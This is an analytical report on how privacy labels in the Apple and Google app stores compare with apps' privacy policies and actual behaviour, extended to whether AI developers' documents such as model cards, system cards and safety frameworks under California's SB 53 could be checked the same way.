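Many apps are in both stores, so researchers can also compare an app's Apple label with its Google label. This needs no language model, but it is difficult to identify the same app in both stores and to match the two companies' categories.

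In *Comparing Privacy Labels of Applications in Android and iOS*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues matched apps across the two stores if they had the same name and either the same policy link or the same web domain. They checked 450 of the pairs by hand and found no wrong matches. About 100,000 apps had labels in both stores, and at least 60% of these differed on some type of data or its purpose, though the paper's introduction gives 51.5%. The labels differed on whether the app collects any data at all for 22% of apps. KineMaster, a video editor with over 400 million downloads, reported no collection on Google Play but listed location and identifiers on the App Store.

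Rodriguez and colleagues used a smaller and stricter sample. They matched apps by logo and kept only pairs whose two privacy policies had the same text, which left 822 apps with both labels. They compared only data collection, and only for location, contact details, identifiers, health and fitness, and sensitive information such as ethnicity or religion. The two labels still differed for 66.5% of the apps. Of the 503 apps that reported collecting data in both stores, only 16 had labels that agreed on every type.

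An app may behave differently on the two systems, and Apple and Google define collection differently, so both labels can be correct. But if the labels disagree about a data type, a single policy can't match both. In an audit of labels against policies, even a perfect reading of the policy would therefore produce a mismatch in at least one store for about two-thirds of these apps, unless the policy treats the iOS and Android versions separately.

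### Why the rates differ

The table lists the comparisons of labels with policies, from the lowest headline rate to the highest.

| Study | Apps compared | Items checked | What counts as a disagreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 40 popular Google Play apps | Whole documents, by hand | A major discrepancy | 40% |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | About 689,000 apps from both stores | Broad practices and data categories | Mainly items on the label but not in the policy | At least 40% |
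| Silva and colleagues | 3,400 popular Google Play games, one per policy | 22 data items | Anything short of a perfect match | 53% |
| Silva and colleagues | 1,254 other Google Play apps, one per policy | 22 data items | Anything short of a perfect match | 61% |
| Mozilla | The same 40 apps | Whole documents, by hand | Any discrepancy | Nearly 80% |
| Jain and colleagues | 61,596 iOS apps | 32 data types | At least one mismatch in either direction | 88.0% |
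| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 Google Play apps | 14 data categories | Label omits at least one category of collected data | Over 90% |
| Ali and colleagues | 172,924 iOS apps with a "Data Not Collected" label | Whether the app collects data | No statement in the policy that it collects none | 97% |

The highest rate applies only to apps with empty labels, which a single sentence in the policy can contradict. Apps whose policies contradict their empty labels make up about 36% of all the apps that Ali and colleagues analysed.

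Most of the other rates are shares of apps with at least one mismatch, and these rise quickly with the number of items checked. If each item has the same chance *p* of a mismatch, independently of the others, then for *n* items:

share of apps with at least one mismatch = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each item independently has a 5% chance of a mismatch, 23% of apps will have at least one when five items are checked, 51% when 14 are checked and 81% when 32 are checked. So even if the documents agreed perfectly, software that misread one item in 20 would flag about four apps in five in a check of 32 data types. Mismatches tend to cluster in certain apps, which lowers these shares, but the effect is still large enough to make rates based on different numbers of items a poor guide to which labels are worse. Counting mismatched entries instead of apps avoids this problem. The mismatch rate per entry was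 about 17% in Jain and colleagues' study and 33% for the collection entries in Khatun and Bello's.

The disagreement rate also depends on how many mismatches an app needs to be counted. In the audit by Jain and colleagues, 88.0% of apps had at least one mismatch, 76.1% had at least two, and 65.0% had at least three.

The choice of apps seems to matter less. Popular apps in that audit averaged 5.15 discrepancies and the others 5.44. There is also little sign that one store's labels are generally worse. Khandelwal and colleagues looked for broad practices that were on the label but missing from the policy, and found rates of 5% and 6% on Google Play and 4% and 5% on the App Store.

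The studies' most consistent finding is that policies usually disclose more than labels do. This held whether the software was trained on developers' labels, on law students' annotations or with the help of a large language model.

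## How many of the reported mismatches are real?

A mismatch is real if the label and the policy still differ after a careful person has read both, kept only the statements about this app and applied the store's definitions. No audit has tested its mismatches in all three ways, but the published figures allow rough estimates. Misreading by the software could account for about half of the mismatches that Jain and colleagues reported, and about one in seven of the collection mismatches that Khatun and Bello reported. Policies that cover several apps account for some of the rest, and the stores' exemptions account for an unknown share, probably largest for data sharing.

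### Errors in reading the policy

In the test by Jain and colleagues, the classifiers' answers differed from the label for 8.7% of entries. If they were wrong equally often in the audit, they made about 2.8 errors per app (32 × 0.087), and the audit reported 5.32 mismatches per app. Simply subtracting one number from the other would be slightly wrong, because an error can also hide a real mismatch. A better estimate comes from this equation:

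reported rate = real rate × (1 − error rate) + (1 − real rate) × error rate

The reported mismatches include real mismatches that the software reads correctly and matching entries that it misreads. The reported rate was 16.6% (5.32 of 32), which gives a real mismatch rate of about 9.6%. Of the 5.3 mismatches reported for an average app, about 2.8 would be real and 2.5 false.

Errors affect the headline figure, the 88.0% of apps with at least one mismatch, much more. If each of an app's 32 entries has an independent 8.7% chance of error, then 1 − 0.913³², or about 95%, of apps would be reported as having at least one mismatch even if every label agreed with its policy.

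| Mismatches per app | Expected from errors alone | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 95% | 88.0% |
| At least 2 | 78% | 76.1% |
| At least 3 | 54% | 65.0% |

Only the audit's figure in the last row is higher than errors alone would produce, so the 88.0% figure is not evidence of real mismatches by itself. The average of 5.32 is better evidence because it is almost twice what errors alone would produce.

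These estimates assume that the classifiers' error rate was the same in the audit as in the test. But the audit left out uncertain predictions, while the test used typical policies and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels. The equal numbers probably made the test error rate too low, because most real labels omit most data types and the classifiers did worse on omitted types. Averaged over the 32 data types, they were wrong for 10.8% of the test labels that omitted the type and 6.6% of those that listed it. At the 10.8% rate, they would falsely report about 3.5 omissions for an app with an empty label. The audit reported an average of 4.70 omissions per label.

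The results for credit information are a reason to be wary of the test. The classifier was right about credit information in all 150 test policies. In the audit, it found no mention of credit information in the policies of 62.4% of the apps whose labels listed it. Either most developers of these apps left it out of their policies, or the test policies were much easier to classify than the rest.

Reported mismatches are more reliable for some data types than for others. When the label omitted the item, the test error rate was 33% for "Other Usage Data" and 32% for performance data, but 1% for the user's name. Among apps whose labels omitted the name, 42.9% had a policy that seemed to report collecting it. Even if the true error rate is several times higher than in the test, many of those mismatches must be real.

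Misreading explains a smaller share of the mismatches that Khatun and Bello found. Their precision (91.4%) and recall (93.0%) for collection don't directly give an error rate per entry, but their other results imply that the software found about 6.3 of the 14 categories in an average policy. About 0.5 of these would be wrong, and the software would have missed about 0.4 others. That is roughly one error per app, or 6.9% of entries, compared with 4.6 collection mismatches per app (14 × 0.331). The same equation implies that about 0.7 of the 4.6 mismatches would be false.

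The study's main figure, omissions in over 90% of apps, is also more reliable. If the software's errors are independent, the categories it wrongly found in policies would create a false omission in at most about 40% of apps.

About one in four of the omissions that Ferrari and colleagues' software reported turned out to be false when checked by hand, which is somewhat worse than these estimates.

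### Vague statements about sharing

Many policies say that the company "may share your information" without saying which information. Khatun and Bello treated such a statement as covering every category of data the app collects, and used this rule in the answer key for their accuracy test. The software's 89.9% precision for sharing therefore can't show whether the rule is right. The rule is probably wrong for Bluesky, whose list of shared data included passwords and passport numbers.

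The team found vague statements of this kind in the policies of 1,315 apps (21.7%). Without these statements, they estimated that the mismatch rate for sharing would fall from 31.1% to 24.3%, and the proportion of entries that appeared in the policy but not on the label would fall from 26.0% to 20.4%. They concluded that vague statements alone do not explain the sharing mismatches.

That conclusion is probably right, but the test is weak because the team did not recount the 1,315 apps. They multiplied the mismatch rates by 0.783, the share of apps without vague statements. This assumes that the apps with vague statements had an average number of mismatches, but the rule should have given them more. The average policy lists about 6.3 categories as collected and 4.6 as shared, while the rule counts every category collected under a vague policy as shared. A recount would probably lower the 26.0%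 rate to below 20.4%.

After the adjustment, the share of entries that appeared on the label but not in the policy fell from 5.0% to 3.9%. If vague statements no longer counted as disclosure, policies would disclose less, so this share could only stay the same or rise.

### One policy for many apps

Silva and colleagues report that 64.9% of the games in their sample reuse a policy, although the counts in their appendix (4,526 of 7,770) give 58%. One policy covered 67 games. If a developer has 19 card games and one game that uses a map, the statement "we may collect your location" in their shared policy is true of the developer, and the card games' labels correctly omit location.

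To estimate the effect, the team combined the labels of all the games under each policy and compared the policy with the combined label. On average, the combined label included about 33% of the items that the policy listed as collected, up 9.26 percentage points from about 24% for individual labels. For shared items, the figure rose 6.63 points, from about 21% to 28%. About two-thirds of the collected items in a policy were still missing from every label, on average.

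The averages probably understate how much reuse matters for shared policies. Combining labels changes nothing for a policy with only one game, and only about a third of the 3,400 policies had more than one. If the averages cover all 3,400, the gain for shared policies was about 27 points. The combined labels also left out the developers' less popular games and their websites, which the same policy may cover.

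Policy reuse also affected the audit by Jain and colleagues, who found that 34.5% of their policies were duplicates. When several apps shared a policy, the team trained the classifiers to predict every data type listed on any of those apps' labels, but the audit compared the predictions with each app's own label. Even a perfect classifier would therefore flag omissions for any app that collects fewer types of data than the others sharing its policy.

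Developers who copy a template can also end up with clauses about data their app never collects. Ali and colleagues compared policies with 15 templates and found that the policies of 65% of apps resembled one. They counted a policy as a match if more than half of its sentences resembled more than half of those in the template. Standard legal clauses tend to be worded alike, so some of these policies may not have come from a template. The team suggests that templates contribute to mismatches but does not report whether apps with template-like policies have more of them.

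Shared policies can also multiply errors, because software that misreads one sentence in a policy reports a false mismatch for every app that uses it. In the data that Ali and colleagues collected, ChowNow, an online ordering service, is behind the apps of 3,182 restaurants.

### What the stores let developers leave out

Neither Apple nor Google requires developers to list data that the app processes only on the user's device. Google also exempts messages that the developer can't read because of end-to-end encryption, and payment card details that a payment service collects without the app seeing them. Developers don't have to tell Google about sharing that consists of transfers to service providers, transfers for legal reasons, transfers of fully anonymised data, or transfers that the user requests or agrees to after a prominent notice in the app. Privacy policies often mention all of these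 exempt cases.

Apple has no general exemption for service providers. Developers must include data that analytics tools and other outside code collect from the app, but they can leave out data that users knowingly submit in something like an occasional feedback form, as long as nobody uses it for advertising or tracking. Apple also exempts some data collected in health research and regulated financial services. If an app receives a precise location but makes it approximate before storing it, the label needs to list only the approximate location.

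Under these rules, a label and a policy can both be correct and still differ. Suppose an invented hiking app on Google Play has a label that lists "Personal info" as collected and nothing as shared. Its policy contains four statements about data:

| Statement in the policy | Google's rule | What the software reports |
|---|---|---|
| We use your location to find nearby trails. | The server deletes the location after answering, so the store page does not show it. | Label omits collection of location |
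| We sort your photos by trail. | The sorting happens on the phone, so it is not collection. | Label omits collection of photos |
| You can send messages to other hikers. | End-to-end encryption makes the messages unreadable to the developer. | Label omits collection of messages |
| A hosting company stores your name and email address. | The hosting company is a service provider, so this is not sharing. | Label omits sharing of personal info |

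The software reports three omissions for collection, close to the average of 3.3 that Khatun and Bello found. A label can therefore have a typical number of reported omissions and no errors, though few real apps would use so many exemptions at once.

Labels can also list items that a reader wouldn't expect from the policy. The label for Apple's Messages app includes "Search History" because, according to Apple, the app looks up the encryption keys of the people the user writes to, and Apple logs these queries. A policy could describe this accurately without any software recognising it as search history.

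Jain and colleagues trained their classifiers on developers' labels, so the classifiers may have learned to ignore data that developers are allowed to leave out. That would lead to fewer false mismatches than with software that translates a policy directly into the store's categories.

The available results don't show how many mismatches the exemptions explain. For data sharing, researchers would need to know who receives the data and on what terms, but Khatun and Bello used yes-or-no entries that include neither.

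Users may still care about data that an exemption covers. In November 2025, OpenAI reported a security breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company it used on the website for its API, which developers use to build on its models. According to Khatun and Bello, the breach exposed some API users' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but did not affect ChatGPT users. Under Google's exemption for service providers, an app can leave such a transfer off its label. The resulting mismatch does not violate Google's rules, but it still matters to a user who wants to know which companies hold their data.

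### Confusion or concealment?

Studies of developers point to confusion more often than concealment. Li and colleagues, whose research Khatun and Bello summarise, watched developers fill in Apple's labels and interviewed them. Many errors came from misunderstanding the terms or being unsure what to report. According to Jain and colleagues, the developers' misconceptions led them to report too much as well as too little. A wish to hide data collection would not explain the over-reporting. A later study by Khandelwal and colleagues found similar problems with Google's form, including ambiguous terms, data collected by other companies' code in the developers' apps, and difficulty keeping the form up to date.

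The stores' instructions to developers are not always clear. For example, Google says in one place that data a server uses only briefly and does not store "needs to be included in your form response" and in another that "you do not need to include it". This contradiction doesn't affect the store page, which leaves out such data either way.

Lawyers often write the privacy policy, while the app's developers fill in the label. Ali and colleagues suggest that this division of work causes some of the mismatches, and argue that inaccurate labels are not necessarily the developers' fault.

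Interviews are a poor way to detect concealment, however, because a developer who hides data collection is unlikely to volunteer for a study or admit it. Developers also have a motive to leave data off their labels, as Ali and colleagues cite evidence that labels listing sensitive data reduce demand for an app. Privacy policies carry the opposite incentive, because an incomplete policy can bring legal trouble, which encourages companies to mention everything.

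The same team found that Venmo, Southwest Airlines, OpenTable and Indeed listed many types of data on their labels but reported tracking less fully, although their policies described third parties collecting data for advertising. The team suggests that the developers may have misread Apple's exemptions. But a company that wanted its label to look better would also leave out tracking, and it isn't possible to tell from the documents alone which explanation is right.

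### What a reviewer should do with a flag

A flag is a reason to look at the documents, and not yet a finding against the developer. A reviewer can rule out most false alarms in this order:

1. Open the policy and find the sentence behind the flag. If the sentence does not name the type of data, the mismatch is unproven.
2. Check that the sentence applies to this app, and not only to the developer's website or another product.
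3. Check whether one of the store's exemptions could cover the practice.
4. Ask the developer about anything that remains.

Items on the label but missing from the policy are a good place to start. Jain and colleagues consider these more likely to be compliance problems, because a label describes one app while a policy may cover several. Shared policies and store exemptions can explain why a label lists less than the policy, but they rarely explain why it lists more. The main risk is that the software missed something in the policy, which a reviewer can check quickly. These mismatches are also far less common than omissions from labels.

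Khatun and Bello recommend that Google run an automated check whenever a developer submits an app, and show users a consistency score on the store page. The check seems sensible, since the developer could correct the label or explain the difference before publication. The public score is riskier because the hiking app would lose points for a correct label, and any developer could raise their score by deleting details from the policy.

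## Which document matches what the app does?

Neither document is a reliable guide to what an app does. Tests of real apps suggest that labels omit more of the data an app uses than policies do, but that apps usually do use the data their labels list. The developer writes both documents, so comparing them can't show whether either is accurate, and Ali and colleagues warn that neither can serve as ground truth. Checking them requires evidence of the app's behaviour, much as claims about an AI model need independent tests.

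For any one type of data, both documents can be right, the label alone can be wrong, the policy alone can be wrong, or both can be wrong in agreement. Which case applies depends on the app:

| Label | Policy | If the app collects the data | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Both right | Both wrong |
| no | yes | Label wrong | Policy wrong |
| yes | no | Policy wrong | Label wrong |
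| no | no | Both wrong | Both right |

Comparing an app's privacy label with its privacy policy can't show which one matches what the app does. If they differ, one of them is wrong, assuming that both describe the same app under the same definitions. Shared policies and store exemptions often mean that they don't. Both documents may also be wrong even when they agree. The worst case for users is an app that collects data neither document mentions, because nothing draws attention to it.

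### Reading the app's code

Silva and colleagues used static analysis, which examines an app's code without running it, on about 5,000 of the games in PrivPRISM. An Android app must declare the permissions it wants, such as access to the phone's precise location, in a file called the manifest. The team's software listed these permissions and searched the compiled code for calls to Android functions that need them. It then translated the permissions and calls into the data types it had used for the labels and policies.

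The policies covered 66.8% of the potential accesses to sensitive data, and the labels covered 36.4%. The software found access to location in 98.3% of the games, to financial information in 84.3% and to user accounts in 58.7%. Policies covered location access in 64.1% of cases, financial information in 52.6% and user accounts in 44.5%. Labels covered each of the three in fewer than 40% of cases.

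These figures probably make the labels look worse than they are, since it is hard to believe that nearly every popular game collects its players' locations. Code that can read the user's location may never run. For example, a game may include another company's advertising library (a package of ready-made code) with a location feature that the game never switches on. Google's form also asks only about data that leaves the device, and this kind of static analysis doesn't check whether the data leaves.

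The measure also favours broad policies, since a policy that listed every data type would cover 100% of the accesses. Silva and colleagues found many data types in policies that appeared in neither the label nor the code, and they suggest that developers added these as a precaution. By contrast, the data types on labels usually did appear in the code, so a label is more reliable when it lists a data type than when it omits one.

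Static analysis can also miss data collection. An app needs no permission to collect names or health details that users type in. Some apps download more code after installation, which a search of the original package won't find.

### Recording the app's traffic

Dynamic analysis means running the app and recording what it does, including what it sends over the network. Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, tested 2,611 apps from the Spanish Google Play store. Some came from public bodies such as city councils, and the rest were popular commercial apps. The test had four steps:

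1. The software installed the app on one of three Android phones, which the team had modified to make encrypted traffic readable, and granted the permissions the app declared.
2. It left the app alone for two minutes, then tapped and swiped at random for three.
3. It searched the traffic for values known to be on the phone, such as its advertising ID, coordinates and model name.
4. It compared the results with the policy and, separately, with the label. If the app sent a type of data that a document did not list, the team counted an omission.

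Of the 2,187 apps with a usable policy, 1,248 sent personal data during the test, and 39.3% of those sent something their policy omitted. That is 22.5% of all the policies. The equivalent figure for the 2,441 labels was only 7.7%, so labels seem to do better than policies here, the opposite of what Silva and colleagues found. The breakdown by type of data explains most of the difference:

| Data the app sent | Policies that omitted it | Labels that omitted it |
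|---|---|---|
| Phone model, build number and similar details | 18.9% | No matching category |
| Device IDs | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Tracking elements (the advertising ID) | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Location | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Any of these | 22.5% | 7.7% |

Most of the policies' omissions were technical details such as the phone's model and build number. The team did not match these to any category on Google's label, so a label could not omit them. Without the row for technical details, between 4.8% and 9.1% of policies would have an omission, depending on how much the other rows overlap. The labels' omission rate of 7.7% is within that range.

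Labels omitted device IDs and location more often than policies did, as in the study by Silva and colleagues. The difference for location is tiny, with about 17 labels and 11 policies omitting it. Policies omitted tracking elements more often than labels did, but this result is hard to interpret because the team's published mapping has no such category for labels, and the advertising ID also counts as a device ID.

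The phone model is also one of the less serious omissions. Millions of people share the same model, and Android apps commonly send it in the header of every web request, probably without the developer thinking about it. Moran and colleagues point out that combining such details with others can still help a company recognise a device.

The choice of apps also widened the gap. The policies of 49.5% of the public-sector apps had omissions, compared with 15.1% for the commercial apps, while labels had omissions at nearly the same rate in both groups (7.1% and 7.9%). Silva and colleagues' main result covers only popular games, so it includes no comparable group of apps with weak policies.

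The two studies also tested different data. The Spanish study used random taps that never entered a name, email address or password, so it provides little evidence about accounts and payments, where Silva and colleagues found large gaps in the labels. Labels, policies and code agreed better on device identifiers, which make up most of the label data the Spanish test could check. The studies are therefore compatible, and where they cover the same data, labels appear to omit somewhat more than policies in both.

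### What a test run misses

A traffic test can find only what the app sends during the test, so Moran and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an automated test of iPhone apps misses. Four students explored 81 apps by hand until they thought they had seen every screen. They found 122 cases in which an app's label omitted some data or gave the wrong purpose for it.

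The team's software then tapped through the same apps for three minutes each. It triggered 43% as many calls to the relevant iPhone functions as the students had and produced 61% as much traffic. It reported 75 cases, of which 67 were correct. Those 67 were about 55% of what the students found, though the paper gives 60.6%. Logins were a major obstacle, as 34 of the missed cases were in apps that required a code sent by email or phone.

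The traffic a test records also depends on how the tester answers consent requests. Borcsiczky, Moog and Nelson (2026), in *Investigating Data Flows from Android Games*, recorded the traffic of 50 puzzle games. Refusing consent or opting out of data collection had inconsistent effects, and sometimes the outgoing traffic increased. A tester who always presses "accept" may therefore not see the most data an app will send.

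It can also be unclear which app caused the traffic. On Android, system services often act on an app's behalf, which hides the source of an action, as *An Empirical Comparison of Security and Privacy Characteristics of Android Messaging Apps* (2026) explains. Similarly, three of the eight false alarms in the iPhone test came from data that the phone itself had sent to Apple, for which the app's developer isn't responsible.

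Some apps cannot be tested on modified phones. Xiao and colleagues selected 6,332 apps, but about a fifth of them crashed or resisted the monitoring. Even a perfect recording ends when the data reaches the company's server. The correct label may depend on whether the company deletes a location after using it or links it to the user's account, which the recording can't show.

### When both documents miss the same data

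Earlier traffic tests found undeclared data at very different rates:

- Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, ran 1,687 apps from the German App Store without touching the screen. They searched the traffic for 18 "honey-data" points, which are values planted so that testers can recognise them. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that their label did not declare.
- Xiao and colleagues fully tested 5,102 iPhone apps, and 3,281 of them (64%) sent data missing from the label. Counting wrong or incomplete purposes as well, 3,423 had a faulty label.
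- Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, tested nearly 5,000 Android apps over time. According to Silva and colleagues, 81% misrepresented their practices on the label.

The rate in the German study is low partly because the apps were left untouched, which reveals less than having software tap through them. The 64% is probably too high for the App Store as a whole, because Xiao and colleagues chose apps whose code could read sensitive data or whose documents disagreed. The 7.7% from the Spanish study is low partly because the team could check only a few of the data types on the labels, so an app that sent email addresses or messages without declaring them would have passed.

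Xiao and colleagues also tried to estimate how often the label and the policy are both wrong in the same way. Of the 3,281 apps that sent data missing from the label, 2,346 had a label and policy that agreed, so the team concluded that both omitted the data. The policy was right and the label wrong in only 238 apps.

The first number is probably much too high. The team inferred that a policy had missed the data if an earlier automated check had found no mismatch between that policy and the label, and did not compare the policies with the traffic. That check found mismatches in only 2,029 (about 1%) of the 161,262 apps whose code could read sensitive data. Other audits found them in 40% or more of apps, so the check very likely missed many policies that did disclose the data.

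Still, some apps probably have the same gap in both documents, because developers often don't know what the libraries in their apps collect. Some library makers publish guides for filling in Apple's label, and Xiao and colleagues compared 18 of these guides with the libraries' traffic. Fourteen were incomplete, incorrect or vague. The guide for Flurry Analytics, for instance, did not mention location, but the library collected precise location from 76 apps. A developer who trusted the guide would leave location off the label and have no reason to add it to the policy.

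Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden (2024) used static analysis to reach a similar conclusion about Android in *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* They blame Google's unclear definitions and a lack of tools to help developers find out what their apps collect.

### What a document check is good for

Comparing documents is a quick way to choose which apps to put through a behavioural test. Xiao and colleagues downloaded 366,685 apps, but their four iPhones could test only about 600 a day, so testing them all would have taken about 20 months. Ali and colleagues, who call document comparison a "first-level check", used it to cover even more apps. It requires no phones or logins and also works for apps that refuse to run on a modified phone.

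The check is worse at picking out the apps that send undeclared data. The iPhone study allows a rough comparison among apps whose code could read sensitive data. Of the 417 sampled apps whose label and policy disagreed, 238 (57%) sent data missing from the label. Of the 3,668 whose label and policy agreed, 2,346 (64%) did. Apps with a mismatch were therefore no more likely to send undeclared data, although a better document check might have shown a difference.

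Many flags will also not lead to a confirmed error in the label. In the Spanish study, 52.4% of the apps with both documents had a policy that listed something missing from the label, but the traffic test found omissions in only 7.7% of labels. The missing item probably didn't belong on some of the other labels, and in other cases the test could not have detected the data.

Ali and colleagues ran a small traffic test on 39 apps whose labels and policies seemed to disagree about advertising or tracking. They opened each app and recorded which internet domains it contacted. The apps contacted many tracking domains, most often Facebook's and Google's. For 15 of the apps, the label declared tracking but the software had found no mention of it in the policy. Several of those policies were vague, behind another link, or missing because of a broken link, so checking them by hand would have resolved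 some of the mismatches without a traffic test.

A flag gives testers something specific to look for. If the policy mentions location and the label doesn't, a tester can open the app's map and search the traffic for coordinates, which is more likely to show whether the app sends location data than three minutes of random taps. Testers should also include some apps whose documents agree, because comparing the documents won't flag data that both leave out.

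## Which AI documents can be paired, and which has authority?

AI developers publish several pairs of documents that software could compare, but none fits the method as well as an app's label and policy do. In most pairs, neither document overrides the other. The main exception is the safety framework, a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds when a model has them. California has required the largest developers to follow their frameworks since January 2026, so a system card that describes practices that differ from the framework could be evidence of a violation.

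### Five conditions behind the app check

The comparison of labels with policies depends on five conditions, and apps don't meet all of them equally well:

1. The same author describes the same object in both documents. Apps meet this condition unless one policy covers several of them.
2. Both documents fit one closed schema, such as Google's 14 categories.
3. Readers know which document has authority. Otherwise a reviewer who confirms a mismatch can't tell the developer which document to correct.
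4. Both documents date from the same time. A crawler can save an app's current label and policy on the same day, although the developer may have edited them months apart.
5. Something outside the documents can test them, such as an app's code and network traffic.

### Labels and policies under the law

The privacy policy is the formal legal statement, while the label is only an app store requirement. That is a good reason to use the policy as the reference when comparing them, but an accurate policy doesn't excuse a false label.

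Section 5 of the FTC Act allows the US Federal Trade Commission to act against companies for deceptive practices. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) named this as the enforcement risk for developers with inaccurate privacy labels. Section 5 also applies to privacy policies. If a label says an app collects nothing but the app sends users' data to advertisers, an accurate privacy policy is a poor defence because few users open it.

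False labels were easy to find from the start. MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021) describes a spot check by Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post. One game, Satisfying Slime Simulator, was labeled "No Data Collected" but sent the phone's advertising identifier to companies such as Facebook, Google and Unity. People often install VPN apps to protect their privacy, but another 2021 report, cited by Troutman Pepper, found inaccuracies in the labels of 19 of the top 20 VPN apps in the US store.

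Legal cases over a false privacy label are much harder to find. The closest example concerns the age rating, another item on an app's store page. In Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Announces Lawsuit Against TikTok for Misrepresentations*, the state demands that TikTok present its platform honestly in app stores. According to State AG Report's *Rated Teen, Acting Mature*, the complaint alleges that TikTok got a rating of 13 and up by misrepresenting how often adult-themed material appears on the platform. If that argument succeeds, it could plausibly extend to privacy labels, which also depend on what the developer tells the store.

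### Five possible pairs of AI documents

Two laws matter most for AI documents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report, a short set of facts about each model they deploy. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for the public, business customers and regulators.

| Pair | Shorter document | Who can read them | Law | Which prevails |
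|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and free text on Hugging Face | Metadata | Anyone | Mainly the law on licences | Neither, but the licence itself governs use of the model |
| Model card and technical report | Usually the model card | Anyone | SB 53, if one of them contains the transparency report | Neither |
| Launch summary and full system card | Launch summary | Anyone | SB 53 bans some false statements in both | Neither, though the system card is more formal |
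| System card and safety framework | Usually the framework | Anyone, except for redacted parts | SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework | The framework, on what the developer must do |
| Training-content summary and confidential documentation | Training-content summary | Anyone can read the summary, but only regulators can request the full documentation | Article 53 requires both, with an exemption for some open models | Neither |

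### Metadata and text on Hugging Face

A model card on Hugging Face is a single file that begins with structured metadata, such as the model's licence, and continues in free text. Both parts describe the same model and belong to the same version of the file, so the metadata could serve as the label, although it contains little about safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed the platform's 500 most downloaded models in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* and found that developers often bury safety information in the free text.

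The licence is a better item to check. Suppose a model's metadata lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, while its text forbids military use. The two statements conflict because Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the model. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides a separate list of forbidden uses. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making users aware of them.

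Comparing the two parts of the card would miss the most common conflict of this kind in the sample. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2% of the 500. Alibaba releases them under permissive licences but also has a usage policy that restricts what people may do with them. Neither the cards nor the licences mention that policy, so software would have to find it separately and include it as a third document.

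A check may also need another developer's document. DeepSeek made its distilled models by further training other developers' models on its own model's output. Each distilled model comes under both the MIT licence and the licence of the original model. Checking DeepSeek's card alone would not show whether the two licences are compatible.

Even the licence's authority is uncertain. Open-source licences are copyright licences, and Chae and colleagues point out that there is no settled precedent on whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

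### Model cards, technical reports and launch summaries

A technical report is a research paper on how a developer built and tested a model. It usually goes into more detail than the model card, but no general rule makes either one the official version. A document's name is also a poor guide to its legal status, because SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report inside any larger document, including a model card or system card. A reviewer therefore has to find out which document contains the transparency report.

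Launch summaries can differ from system cards in ways that a yes-or-no schema would miss. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states more cautiously that the company was "treating" the model as High but had no definitive evidence that it reached the threshold. A schema with one entry for "High in cybersecurity" would record a "yes" for both the post and the system card.

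The difference isn't necessarily an error, since a short post can't include every qualification. Still, a reader of the post would think that OpenAI had established something that the system card describes as a precaution. The system card is the better source here because it explains how OpenAI reached its decision, though the law doesn't give it priority over the post.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

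All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The statute, reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists seven items for it:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the types of output it can produce
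- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their safety framework. "Catastrophic risk" means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

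This list is the closest thing in SB 53 to a privacy label, because it's the same for every developer. But most of the seven basic items are uncontroversial facts, and the risk summaries are free text. And if a developer puts the whole list in its system card, there is no separate short document to compare with the card.

Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A checker could then record such items as "withheld" instead of "not stated".

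The law bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models and about how the developer manages that risk. For large developers, it also bans such statements about whether they follow their framework. The ban covers statements outside the transparency report too, such as launch summaries and social media posts. It would not cover a wrong benchmark score or a false claim about training data unless the statement bears on one of these subjects.

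The ban also exempts statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. A California Assembly analysis lists this exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the changes that narrowed the bill. The state's attorney general enforces the penalty, which is now up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

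Even if a contradiction between two documents were confirmed, the developer could therefore still argue that the false statement was unimportant or an honest and reasonable mistake.

### Why a safety framework has authority

SB 53 gives the safety framework more legal force than any other document the developer publishes. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the risks, and how it reviews those measures before deployment.

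But the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the law's minimum was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

Comparing a framework with a system card also differs from comparing a label with a policy. A framework contains conditional rules (if a model reaches a certain threshold, the developer must apply certain safeguards), while a system card reports what the developer found and did. Software would have to identify the rule, determine from the card whether the condition was met, and, if so, look for the safeguards.

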